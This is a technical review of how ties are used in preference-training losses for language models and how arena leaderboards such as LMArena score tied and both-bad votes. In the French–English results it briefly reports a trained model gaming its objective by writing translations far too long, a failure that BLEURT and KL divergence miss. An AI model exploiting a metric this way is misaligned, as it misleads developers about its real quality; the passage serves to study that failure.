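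Training on a tie differs from raising $\beta$, which restrains every change equally. It penalizes only changes that favor one of two equally good answers, so both can still become more probable. But both can also become less probable by the same factor, so ties don't directly prevent likelihood displacement.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also derived the policy that DPO-D would reach if every pair had exact voting shares that follow Davidson's model:

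$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{P(y_1 \text{ wins})}{P(y_2 \text{ wins})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With 40 votes against 30, training would multiply the odds by 1.33 if $\beta$ is 1 and by almost 18 if $\beta$ is 0.1. The share of ties doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that Davidson's model gives the same result as discarding ties when there are only two competitors. So ties help DPO-D only because real training sets usually have one verdict per pair, and the model has to generalize from some pairs to others.

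### Results on translation and summarization

Chen, Yang and colleagues trained DPO-RK and DPO-D on the clear and tied pairs together, using the same data as in the experiments with ordinary DPO, where adding ties made the models worse. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won against 256 human-written summaries, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| $\beta$ | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO-RK, with ties | DPO-D, with ties |
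|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.3% (60.3) | 67.2% (62.6) | 64.8% (82.4) |
| 0.1 | 62.5% (26.8) | 67.6% (40.5) | 71.5% (54.1) |
| 0.3 | 63.7% (10.0) | 68.0% (12.5) | 68.8% (22.5) |
| 0.5 | 59.0% (5.8) | 65.6% (6.2) | 67.2% (9.9) |
| 0.7 | 57.8% (3.8) | 61.7% (4.3) | 64.8% (6.8) |

The best runs are about equal. DPO on clear pairs reached 71.5% at a $\beta$ of 0.07 (not shown in the table), and DPO-D reached the same figure at 0.1. The new losses do better than ordinary DPO when the model stays close to the reference policy. At a divergence of about 10, DPO-D won 67.2% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 63.7%. At about 6, DPO-RK won 65.6% and ordinary DPO won 59.0%. These gaps amount to 9 and 17 summaries out of 256. Chance would move a single win rate by about three percentage points, but the pattern holds across several rows.

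In summarization, the tie-aware runs moved further from the reference policy than ordinary DPO did at the same $\beta$. Only about 15% of the pairs were ties, which was probably too few to outweigh the stronger push on the clear pairs.

Training on ties limited divergence much more clearly in Chinese–English translation, where half the pairs were ties. Ordinary DPO on clear pairs, DPO-RK and DPO-D all reached a best sound BLEURT score of 67.1, but ordinary DPO needed a divergence of at least 29 to do so, compared with 11.7 for DPO-RK and 13.3 for DPO-D. Because DPO-D behaves like half-labels at half its $\beta$, the fairest comparison is between DPO-D at $\beta = 1.0$ and ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$. DPO-D had a divergence of 10.1, compared with 51.0 for ordinary DPO, and scored slightly higher.

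Results were worse for French to English, which had far less training data. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, DPO-D wrote translations more than four times the proper length, and its BLEU score fell to 8.4. DPO-RK's translations were 5% too long at a $\beta$ of 0.2 but 57% too long at 1.2, even though a higher $\beta$ normally makes such problems less likely. Its BLEU score fell from 35.9 to 24.4, but its BLEURT score barely changed because BLEURT doesn't detect this failure. Ordinary DPO trained on the clear pairs wrote translations of the right length at every $\beta$ from 0.5 upwards, and its best BLEURT score was only 0.1 lower.

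Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that a large KL divergence is a good warning of this kind of gaming. But in the DPO-RK run at 1.2, the divergence was only 11.8, about the same as in sound runs of ordinary DPO, so a developer would have to check length and quality separately.

### Telling ties from wins

A model trained on ties should also recognize them in new data. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by having each tie model pick the most probable outcome for their held-out clear and tied pairs. The Davidson rule predicts a tie when the margin is within 1.39 of zero, and the Rao–Kupper rule when it is within 0.85. Guessing at random between clear and tied would be right half the time.

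| Training, at $\beta = 0.1$ | Accuracy, Rao–Kupper rule | Accuracy, Davidson rule |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| DPO, with ties | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 73.1% | not reported |
| DPO-D, with ties | not reported | 73.8% |

DPO-RK correctly identified 71.7% of ties and 74.5% of clear pairs. This was a much better balance than DPO trained on clear pairs alone, which missed two-thirds of the ties. Accuracy fell as $\beta$ increased, to 58.5% for DPO-RK and 62.7% for DPO-D at $\beta = 1$.

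On tied pairs, the standard deviation of the margins was 1.3 for DPO-RK and 2.0 for DPO-D at a $\beta$ of 0.1, compared with 13.2 for DPO trained on clear pairs. Part of this drop only reflects smaller margins overall. For ordinary DPO trained with ties, the standard deviation was 4.8, twice its average margin of 2.4 on clear pairs. For DPO-RK and DPO-D, it was less than half the average margin on clear pairs, which was 2.9 and 4.6 respectively. The new losses separated clear pairs from ties better, while adding ties to ordinary DPO mostly shrank all the margins.

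These tests used BLEURT to choose the ties in both the training and test data. They show that a model can learn which translations BLEURT scores alike, but a human reader might think one of those translations is better, or see no difference in quality between two that BLEURT scores far apart.

### TODO: the same loss on larger datasets

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the Rao–Kupper version of DPO in *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization). The TODO loss is the DPO-RK loss with a smaller threshold. The TDPO loss of Liu, Ge and Zhu has the same form.

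Guo and colleagues took most of their ties from UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores to identify them. One prompt asks what activity Ninette de Valois did for a living. Both answers name ballet and describe her as a choreographer and founder, and GPT-4 scored both 8.5, but the standard version of the dataset still marks one of them as the winner. Such exact ties make up 12.1% of the standard version and 17.0% of all pairs in the original data. The 12.1% matches the share of pairs that Pang and colleagues used as close pairs for imitation, which supports the guess that most of those were exact ties.

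Guo and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with 0, 10, 20 or 30% ties. The size stayed fixed, so every tie replaced a pair with a clear preference. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for three epochs with DPO and with TODO, at a $\beta$ of 0.01.

On RewardBench, TODO scored higher than DPO in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. But it also scored higher when the training set contained no ties, by 2.6 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Llama. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant threshold, so the threshold accounts for much of the gain. Adding 10% ties raised TODO's score from 73.64 to 73.66 for Mistral and from 76.0 to 76.8 for Llama. Larger shares of ties gave no further improvement.

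The multiple-choice benchmarks don't help much either. They mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and Llama 3 8B's average on six of them barely changed, from 71.06% before preference training to 71.13% after the best TODO run.

### Human ties and the choice of threshold

Guo and colleagues also ran what is apparently the only published test of a tie-aware DPO loss on ties judged by people. They trained Mistral 7B on 20,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in 96 languages, with either no ties or the 17% that occur naturally. They then measured how often the model gave the higher reward to the preferred answer in 1,500 held-out pairs with a clear preference.

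| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO, threshold 0.1 | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, threshold 0.2 | 77.7% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| TODO, threshold 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, threshold 0.8 | diverged | 75.5% | 77.3% | 76.4% |
| TODO, threshold 1.2 | diverged | 75.3% | diverged | diverged |

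With human ties in the data, TODO at the three lowest thresholds was 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points more accurate than DPO trained without ties. That difference is 6 to 15 of the 1,500 pairs, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two points. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers out of 10, adding the Arena ties raised TODO's score from 5.52 to 5.83 at a threshold of 0.1. Adding them also raised ordinary DPO's score from 5.50 to 5.71, contrary to the usual finding that ties harm DPO.

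The Arena ties may also include both-bad votes. Guo and colleagues report a 29.4% tie rate in a public set of Arena conversations, close to the combined rate of ordinary ties and both-bad votes in the early Arena data from *DIAL*. Mixing the two kinds of vote is less risky here than in imitation training, because the tie loss only preserves the odds between the answers and doesn't teach the model to write either one. Mixing them would still erase any real preference between two bad answers.

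Guo and colleagues report a threshold of 0.5, but the TODO figures in their comparison with other methods match the runs at 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 implies that equal answers tie 24% of the time, and a threshold of 0.1 implies 5%. A tie can be the most probable outcome only if the threshold is above 0.69, so a model trained at either value can't label a pair as a tie by the rule that Chen, Yang and colleagues used.

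The tie probability contains the factor $e^{2\eta} - 1$, which the logarithm in the loss turns into an additive constant that has no effect on the model's updates. Guo and colleagues warn against thresholds near zero because this factor shrinks to zero there, but the pull on a tied pair with a margin of 1 is slightly stronger at a threshold of 0.1 than at 0.5 (0.46 compared with 0.44). This fits their experiments, where 0.1 worked as well as any other threshold.

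Large thresholds are riskier. DPO-RK used 1.10 without trouble on the summarization task, while TODO diverged at 1.2 on three of the four datasets, probably because of the difference in $\beta$. On a clear pair, the push stays above one half until the margin reaches the threshold. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, reaching a margin of 1.1 requires the log-odds between the two answers to change by 11. At TODO's $\beta$ of 0.01, it requires a change of 110, which can ruin a language model before the loss levels off. A developer who copies a tie parameter from another paper should also check that paper's $\beta$.

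### A threshold without ties

DPO with an offset, or ODPO, has almost the same loss for clear pairs. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, wanted a large difference in quality to count for more than a small one. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

The function $f$ is increasing, so the offset $\Delta$ grows with the score gap between the two answers, and $\alpha$ sets how much the gap matters. The scores might come from people, a toxicity classifier or a program that runs code.

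ODPO's derivation closely resembles Rao and Kupper's. Amini and colleagues add Gumbel noise to each reward, so the difference between the noisy rewards follows a logistic distribution. The chance that this difference exceeds zero is given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and the chance that it exceeds $\Delta$ is $\sigma(m - \Delta)$. But Rao and Kupper use the same threshold for every pair, and their judge calls a tie when the difference is smaller than the threshold. ODPO assigns no outcome to differences below the offset, so its loss doesn't account for ties.

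Tied answers have a score gap of zero. If $f(0)$ is zero, ODPO's offset is also zero and the loss is ordinary DPO, which still needs a winner. Guo and colleagues suggest putting ODPO's offset into the Rao–Kupper tie formula. This fails for exact ties if the offset comes from the score gap, because a threshold of zero gives ties zero probability and makes the loss infinite. A fixed offset avoids this problem. If a developer enters each tied pair twice, once in each order, with an offset of 1.10, the two ODPO losses add up to the DPO-RK tie loss apart from a constant. Software that supports a constant offset can therefore already run DPO-RK.

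Amini and colleagues tested ODPO by training GPT-2 Large to write more positive movie reviews. They compared many runs on reward and KL divergence and picked out those that no other run beat on both. ODPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% with 7,500. In a test on avoiding toxic text, its share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs but 57% with 10,000. These results support using the size of a preference, but they come from an old model and don't show how to learn from ties.

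In a comparison without ties, Guo and colleagues measured test accuracies of 76.4% for DPO, 76.8% for ODPO and 77.2% for TODO. The differences are within the margin of error. They left ODPO out of the comparisons with ties because it needs the two answers to have different scores.

### Later objectives

Newer methods tend to use ties differently from the DPO-RK loss. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts from ordinary win–loss labels and classifies each one during training as correct, reversed or uninformative. Its "ties" cover pairs of similarly good answers, pairs of similarly bad answers, and pairs on which the model's own margin gives too little evidence, so a judge may never have called any of them equal.

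The method standardizes each pair's DPO margin $m$ with a running average and standard deviation. A high value counts as evidence that the label is right, a low value that it is reversed, and a value near zero that the pair is a tie. Each possibility has its own loss, and the method combines the three, weighted by the evidence. The tie loss, $\log(1 + e^{|m|})$, pushes the margin toward zero. Before weighting, the size of its gradient is 0.73 at a margin of 1 and still about 0.5 near zero.

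Standardizing the margins makes a pair with an average margin the strongest evidence of a tie, although a real tie should have a margin of zero. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of zero has a standardized value of −2 and looks like a reversed label. Cho and colleagues report that in tests with artificial ties, the method could still distinguish reversed labels from weak preferences. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. But it lost to DPO in some of them, including MT-Bench with the smallest Qwen model (42.5%). The win rates measure the whole method, so they don't show how much the tie loss contributes.

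*Beyond Pairs* (2026) compares several answers to the same prompt and leaves tied pairs out of the loss. If a program checks five answers and finds two correct and three wrong, the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer enter the loss, and the four pairs within each group don't. Each answer still contributes to training through its comparisons with the other group. This avoids choosing an arbitrary winner between tied answers, but nothing prevents the model from drifting toward one of the two correct answers.

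Reinforcement learning can use ties to compute the reward, before the language model's loss is calculated. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training on moral arguments, where several arguments for the same prompt compete in a tournament that allows ties. A Rao–Kupper fit estimates each argument's strength from the results, with a penalty on extreme values so that an undefeated argument's strength doesn't grow without limit. The reward is this strength, corrected for length, so two arguments with the same results and length get the same reward.

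There seem to be no independent replications of DPO-RK, DPO-D or TODO. Cho and colleagues' main comparison covers eight rival methods but none of these three. The 2025 DPO survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues puts DPO-RK among methods for pairs and TODO among methods for ranked lists, although TODO trains on pairs with the same loss as DPO-RK. This may have made the connection between them harder to notice. A useful test would compare all three with half-labels and with discarding ties, using a recent model, several random seeds and ties that human annotators marked directly.

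## How do arena leaderboards count ties?

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, counts a tie as half a win for each model, and very probably does the same with both-bad votes. Since May 2026, some of its votes have come from battles that can't end in a tie, so the leaderboard now mixes the half-win rule with discarding ties. Other arenas follow other rules, and the same hundred votes can put a model 53 points ahead under one rule and 82 under another.

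### Elo, one vote at a time

Chatbot Arena first ranked models with online Elo, a method from chess that adjusts both players' ratings after every game. It later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). The University of Michigan (2025) dates the switch to December 2023.

Online Elo compares each result with the one that the ratings predicted:

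$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $E_A$ is A's expected score, which is its chance of winning in the Elo formula. $S_A$ is its actual score, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. The constant $K$ limits how far one vote can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount as A's in the opposite direction.

Suppose A has 1,200 points, B has 1,000, and $K$ is 32, a common value in chess. A's expected score is 0.76.

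| Result | Change for A | A's new rating | B's new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +7.7 | 1,207.7 | 992.3 |
| Tie | −8.3 | 1,191.7 | 1,008.3 |
| B wins | −24.3 | 1,175.7 | 1,024.3 |

The tie costs A slightly more than a win would have earned. Between models with equal ratings, a tie would change nothing.

The order of the votes also matters. If A ties and then wins, it ends with 1,199.9 points, but if it wins and then ties, it ends with 1,198.9. The difference is small, but ratings that update after every vote keep moving. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this both the benefit and the drawback of the online method. It adapts when the competitors change, but it never converges, whereas a single fit to all the votes does. Most models on a leaderboard are fixed versions, so adapting to change has little benefit.

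### Half-wins in the Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once. When ties count as half-wins, it minimizes the half-label loss from reward modeling, summed over the votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer. Chatbot Arena did this by entering each tie twice, once as a win and once as a loss, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes. Each decisive vote has a weight of 2 and each tie entry has a weight of 1, so every vote counts equally. The earlier example of 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties becomes 110 against 90, the same ratio as 55 to 45, and gives the same 35-point lead.

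Arena filters votes before the fit. It counts only votes cast while the models were anonymous, according to its *FAQ*. In July 2025, LMArena announced stricter limits on often-repeated prompts in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which remove about 10% of all votes. This probably changes the mix of votes only a little. Chen and colleagues found that 11.1% of votes on often-repeated prompts were both-bad, compared with 17.1% overall, and that removing the repeats raised the overall share to 17.7%.

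The same month, LMArena began using an improved scheme that gives more weight to battles between models that rarely meet. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, use a version that they trace to the platform's own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). They divide each vote's weight by its model pair's share of all votes, so a tie in a pair with 50 votes counts as much as 100 ties in a pair with 5,000.

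Full reweighting of this kind would give every pair of models the same total weight, and under that condition counting ties as half-wins must rank models in the order of their tallies. The condition holds only if every pair has met at least once, which is unlikely on a board with more than a hundred models.

Arena then multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as purely cosmetic.

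A tie can also affect the next vote. In the interface that LMArena launched in May 2025, a visitor can ask a follow-up question after voting, and two new models answer it. LMArena says both models normally see the winning answer as context. After a tie or a both-bad vote, each model instead sees the previous answer from its own side. One model may therefore continue from a better answer than the other, and after a both-bad vote, both continue from answers the visitor has just rejected. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 data were on follow-up questions, but LMArena doesn't report how many of those came after a tie.

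### What Arena-Rank does with a tie

For years, the leaderboard's code was in a public repository called FastChat. LMArena stopped maintaining the repository after becoming a company, although the company's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still directed readers there in September 2025. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) named a replacement, the Python package Arena-Rank.

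LMArena uses its Arena-Rank package for all its leaderboards, according to its announcement, *Arena-Rank*. The package fits the Bradley–Terry model and an extension of it that adjusts for context, such as an answer's style. Neither model has an outcome for ties, so ties must be either given a numerical score or left out.

With the style adjustment, a tie can count against the model with the more attractive style. Suppose models A and B have equal scores, but A's answer is longer and the style terms predict that A will win 57% of the time. A tie counts as half a win, which is less than predicted, so the fit lowers A's score, the estimated advantage of length, or both.

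LMArena doesn't state in the announcement what number a tie becomes. Its example code loads 140,000 public votes and passes the "winner" column to the fit without removing any rows. That column can contain `model_a`, `model_b`, `tie` or `both_bad`, so the package must handle the last two itself.

Arena almost certainly still scores a tie as one half, because it did so earlier and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no change to the scoring of ties up to 26 October 2026. The evidence that both-bad votes are scored the same way is weaker, because a package that silently dropped them would also run the example. Anyone with the package can check by deleting the both-bad rows and running the example again. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating stays at 1,124.07, the figure in LMArena's published output, the package ignores those rows.

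### Battles that can't end in a tie

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct-chat sessions, where a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena has counted votes from these battles on its leaderboards since 12 May. Users who don't want to choose can skip the vote, and Arena doesn't use the skips, so every vote has a winner.

Many skips are probably ties that the leaderboard doesn't count. Someone who sees no difference between two answers on the ordinary battle page can press the tie button, and the leaderboard records half a win for each model. In a direct chat, the same person might skip the vote, and the leaderboard would record nothing.

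This could widen the gaps between models that haven't changed. Suppose A would lead B by 100 points on decisive votes alone, and 35% of the votes in ordinary battles are ties or both-bad votes. Counting those votes as half-wins reduces A's lead to 64 points. If three in ten votes came from direct battles where people had the same preferences, the lead would rise to 75. Arena expected scores to shift only slightly, and it doesn't publish the share of votes that come from direct chats.

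Arena also found that voters in direct battles favored the answer on the left, and it added a term to the fit to correct for this. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had found very little of this bias in ordinary Arena votes, where people can call a tie. Perhaps some undecided voters in direct battles pick a side by habit because they can't call a tie. But the two sets of votes also come from different years and interfaces, so the missing tie button may not be the cause.

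### How half-wins compress the scale

Let $p$ be the stronger model's share of the decisive votes and $t$ the share of votes that are ties. Under the half-win rule, the stronger model's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - t)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Ties therefore pull a model's score toward one half. The table shows how they affect leads of 100 and 400 points on decisive votes.

| Share of ties | A 100-point lead becomes | A 400-point lead becomes |
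|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 327 |
| 20% | 79 | 272 |
| 35% | 64 | 206 |
| 50% | 49 | 151 |

At a given tie rate, ties shrink large leads proportionally more than small ones. If a fifth of the votes are ties, a model that wins all the rest scores 90%, so its lead cannot exceed 382 points.

Ties are less common when one model is much stronger, which limits the half-win rule's effect on large leads. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found that the median pair tied 11.4% of the time, and that the correlation between a pair's tie rate and the size of the stronger model's advantage was −0.575. The rule therefore removes the largest share of a lead when models are close, as they usually are at the top of the leaderboard.

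If voters pick no winner 35% of the time, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 35 votes in 100 and loses about 30. A board that discarded ties would avoid this compression, and the same votes would give the model a 31-point lead.

If ties shrank every gap between models by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. It changes only when some models tie more often than their strength would suggest, and counting a tie as half a win lowers the ratings of strong models in particular. A model rated 400 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.91. A win scores 0.09 more than expected and a tie 0.41 less, so the model needs four and a half wins to make up for one tie. If both models tied by correctly answering a simple question, the stronger one loses points on a prompt that was too easy to show the difference between them.

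Counting ties as half-wins seems to change the overall ranking little. Chen and colleagues computed one set of ratings with ties and both-bad votes as half-wins and another from decisive votes only, and the correlation between the two was 0.999. But shrinking every gap between ratings by a third would leave the correlation at exactly 1, so it can't show whether the ratings were compressed. As with the Tanzanian rankings, neighbors can still trade places at a correlation this high.

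### Rules on other boards

Other arenas often use the same buttons but count the votes differently. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) asks people to play two browser games that AI coding agents built for the same task. It counts ties and both-bad votes as half-wins and discards skipped comparisons. Moondra and colleagues count ties as half-wins but exclude both-bad votes in their analysis of public Arena data. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) excludes ties from the win rates and vote counts on its arena's results page, *Model Rankings*.

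Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 40 choose A, 25 choose B, 20 call a tie and 15 say both answers are bad. These shares of ties and both-bad votes are close to Arena's.

| Rule | Example | Credit for A and B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties and both-bad votes are half-wins | *3D GameDev Arena* | 57.5 and 42.5 | 53 points |
| Ties are half-wins, both-bad votes are excluded | Moondra and colleagues | 50 and 35 | 62 points |
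| Only decisive votes count | MPI-SWS | 40 and 25 | 82 points |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of public Arena votes, uses a fourth coding, in which a win is 1, a tie is 0.5, and both a loss and a both-bad vote are 0. This makes sense as a record of whether a model satisfied the voter. But in the Bradley–Terry model, whatever one side fails to score goes to the other, whereas here a both-bad vote gives neither side anything. The result would therefore depend on whose scores were used. A's scores total 50 out of 100, so a model fitted to them would give A no lead. B's total 35 out of 100, so a model fitted to those would put A 108 points ahead. The both-bad votes need recoding before anyone fits a ranking to this database.

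Some projects handle ties by changing what they ask voters rather than how they score the votes. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a community arena for Basque in which people compare answers on content quality and language quality, then judge overall quality if neither gives a clear winner. This design can record that two answers tie on content but differ in the quality of their Basque, which a single tie button would not show.

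Arena's first video leaderboard let several people vote on the same pair of clips, so its votes could distinguish a pair that everyone called a tie from a pair that split voters evenly. A single vote per pair can't show this difference. In March 2026 Arena limited voting to the person who wrote the prompt, so new video votes no longer show it.

Arena's newer boards rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI agents on signals such as file downloads and retries as well as preferences. AutoEvals, a July 2026 system listed in Arena's *Product Changelog*, ranks models using reward models based on millions of Arena preferences. A reward model hardly ever gives two answers exactly the same score, so a board like this has few ties to count. The treatment of ties still matters, but the developer decides it when training the reward model, and readers of the leaderboard can't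 see that decision.

### What merging both-bad votes loses

Counting a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model treats the vote as evidence that the models are equally good, which it may not be, and discards the voter's judgment that both answers fell short. A leaderboard that combines these votes with ordinary ties can't show whether its top model satisfies people or only disappoints them less often than its rivals do.

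Merging both-bad votes with ties also lets changes in voters' standards affect the scores. In the fourteen unchanged pairs that Chen and colleagues followed, the both-bad share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in about five months. Across their data, 19% of votes were ordinary ties, and the stronger model won about two-thirds of the decisive votes. If those two figures stayed fixed for a pair while its both-bad share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, counting every merged tie as half a win would shrink the stronger model's lead from 77 points to 68. Voters who chose a side would still prefer the stronger model just as often, but a reader might conclude that the weaker one was catching up.

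Excluding both-bad votes from the ranking would prevent this. Reporting them separately would also keep the information about quality, although the raw share would still mix changes in the models with changes in the voters. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the shift in standards on pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it. They tested this on eighteen models, estimating each month's shift from pairs that didn't include the model in question. The correction reduced the average rise in the both-bad share from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking every voter which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable.

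### A model that keeps them apart

Frick and colleagues' main method trains a language model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley–Terry score for every ranked model, so each prompt gets its own leaderboard. To include ties, they replace Bradley–Terry with Rao–Kupper and let its tie threshold vary with the prompt. The method could then predict a high chance of a tie for a simple temperature conversion and a low chance for a request for a poem. They also developed a statistical model that gives "both bad" votes their own probability.

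For both-bad votes, they add an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero and call the result the grounded Rao–Kupper model. Write $\varphi_A = e^{s_A}$ and $\varphi_B = e^{s_B}$ for the strengths, and $\lambda$ for the tie parameter, which is at least 1. Then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \lambda\varphi_B + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi_A + \varphi_B}$$

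Swapping A and B in the first formula gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The paper's formula for a tie leaves out B's wins, which looks like a misprint because the four probabilities then wouldn't add up to one. When $\lambda$ is 1, there are no ties.

The table compares a strong pair with a pair whose strengths are ten times smaller. In both pairs, A is twice as strong as B and $\lambda$ is 2.

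| Strengths of A and B | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 44% | 18% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 22% | 10% | 5% | 63% |

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats these pairs the same, because it uses only the ratio of the two strengths. The grounded model also uses the size of each score, so a high score means both that a language model beats its rivals and that voters rarely reject its answers.

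That extra meaning makes the scores harder to compare over time. If voters become stricter, both-bad votes become more common and the grounded model can fit them only by lowering every score, so an unchanged language model would seem to get worse from one year to the next. A leaderboard that used the grounded model would need the correction Chen and colleagues propose, or something like it. Arena hasn't adopted the grounded model for its main ranking, and Arena-Rank launched with only the Bradley–Terry model and its contextual extension.

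## Which tie rule predicts arena votes best?

The best rule depends on what it has to predict. Models that let the tie rate differ from pair to pair predict the number of ties much better than models with a single tie parameter. But when ratings update after every vote, ignoring ties predicts the next vote slightly better than counting them. Both findings probably occur because many ties reflect the prompt more than the gap between the two language models.

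### One tie parameter for 129 language models

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 statistical models to their 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes. The votes covered 129 language models and 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. Six of the statistical models were versions of Bradley–Terry, twelve of Rao–Kupper and twelve of Davidson.

The original Rao–Kupper and Davidson models have one tie parameter for the whole leaderboard, so the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between two scores. If language models with equal scores tie in 22% of votes, Rao–Kupper predicts ties in 20% of votes for a pair 100 Elo points apart and 8% for a pair 400 points apart. Pairs near the top mostly have close scores, so their predicted tie rates are all about the same. Their real rates vary much more. In their slides, Ameli and colleagues show the rates among the 25 strongest language models on a scale from 15% to 40%.

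Ameli and colleagues report that both original models mispredicted tie rates by more than 10%, with a range of 10–20% in the slides. These seem to be relative errors, so a pair that ties in 30% of its votes might get a prediction of 27% or 33%.

The two original models did almost equally well. Log loss, the average negative-logarithm score per vote, was 1.0095 for Rao–Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson. Over 1.37 million votes, Rao–Kupper's log-likelihood was higher by roughly 700, which is hard to attribute to chance but makes almost no practical difference.

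### A threshold for every pair

Instead of fitting a separate threshold $\eta_{ij}$ for each of the 3,455 pairs, Ameli and colleagues build the thresholds from a smaller set of numbers. Each language model $i$ gets a list of $k$ learned numbers, $g_i$, and a list of $k$ fixed numbers, $\phi_i$. The threshold for a pair is

$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula gives the same threshold whichever language model comes first, and it adds the two models' contributions. Ameli and colleagues rejected a version that multiplies them, because a low value for one language model would then lower the threshold for every pair it belongs to. The rank $k$ controls how flexible the formula is. With 129 language models, there are 1,290 tie parameters at rank 10 and 2,580 at rank 20.

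The fixed numbers come from a cosine formula that uses only a language model's position in the list, so they don't reflect which models resemble each other. At a low rank, shuffling the list could change the fit. At rank 1, the formula can't reproduce a single shared threshold, which probably explains why the rank-1 Rao–Kupper fit had a slightly higher log loss than the original (1.0106 against 1.0095) despite its 128 additional parameters. A simpler method would give each language model one number for how often it ties and add the two numbers for a pair. Ameli and colleagues' 30 fits don't include this method.

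### Does the better fit survive on new pairs?

The table shows the difference, in votes, between the number of ties each fit predicted for a pair and the actual number. Pairs with more votes count for more. In a pair with 2,000 votes, a miss of 100 is five percentage points, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 18.

| Rank of the tie model | Rao–Kupper: fitted data | Rao–Kupper: held-out data | Davidson: fitted data | Davidson: held-out data |
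|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one shared parameter) | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

For the held-out columns, Ameli and colleagues fitted each statistical model to 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. According to Bakshi and colleagues, this test held out whole pairs of language models, so each fit had to predict how often two language models would tie without any data on matches between them. The fitted and held-out columns cover different pairs, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

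On the fitted data, the error fell sixfold from rank 0 to rank 20. On held-out pairs, it fell by about half at rank 10 but returned to its rank 0 level at rank 20. With 2,580 tie parameters for about 3,100 pairs, the fit could memorize many peculiarities of individual pairs. Ameli and colleagues also say that their method cuts errors by two orders of magnitude, but that figure seems to describe each language model's total ties across all opponents, where an excess against one opponent can cancel a shortfall against another.

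A second measure, the KL divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, is less favorable. Ameli and colleagues computed it with equal weight for every pair, however many votes the pair had. For Rao–Kupper on held-out pairs, the divergence was 0.0316 at rank 0 and 0.0317 at rank 10, so the additional parameters helped only on the pairs with many votes. For Davidson, it fell from 0.0328 at rank 0 to 0.0276 at rank 1 and then rose.

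The same tests compare the two simplest rules. Bradley–Terry missed held-out win counts by 27.4 votes with half-wins and by 30.0 with ties discarded. This slightly favors half-wins, but Ameli and colleagues scored each fit against its own version of the votes, so the two fits were predicting different win counts.

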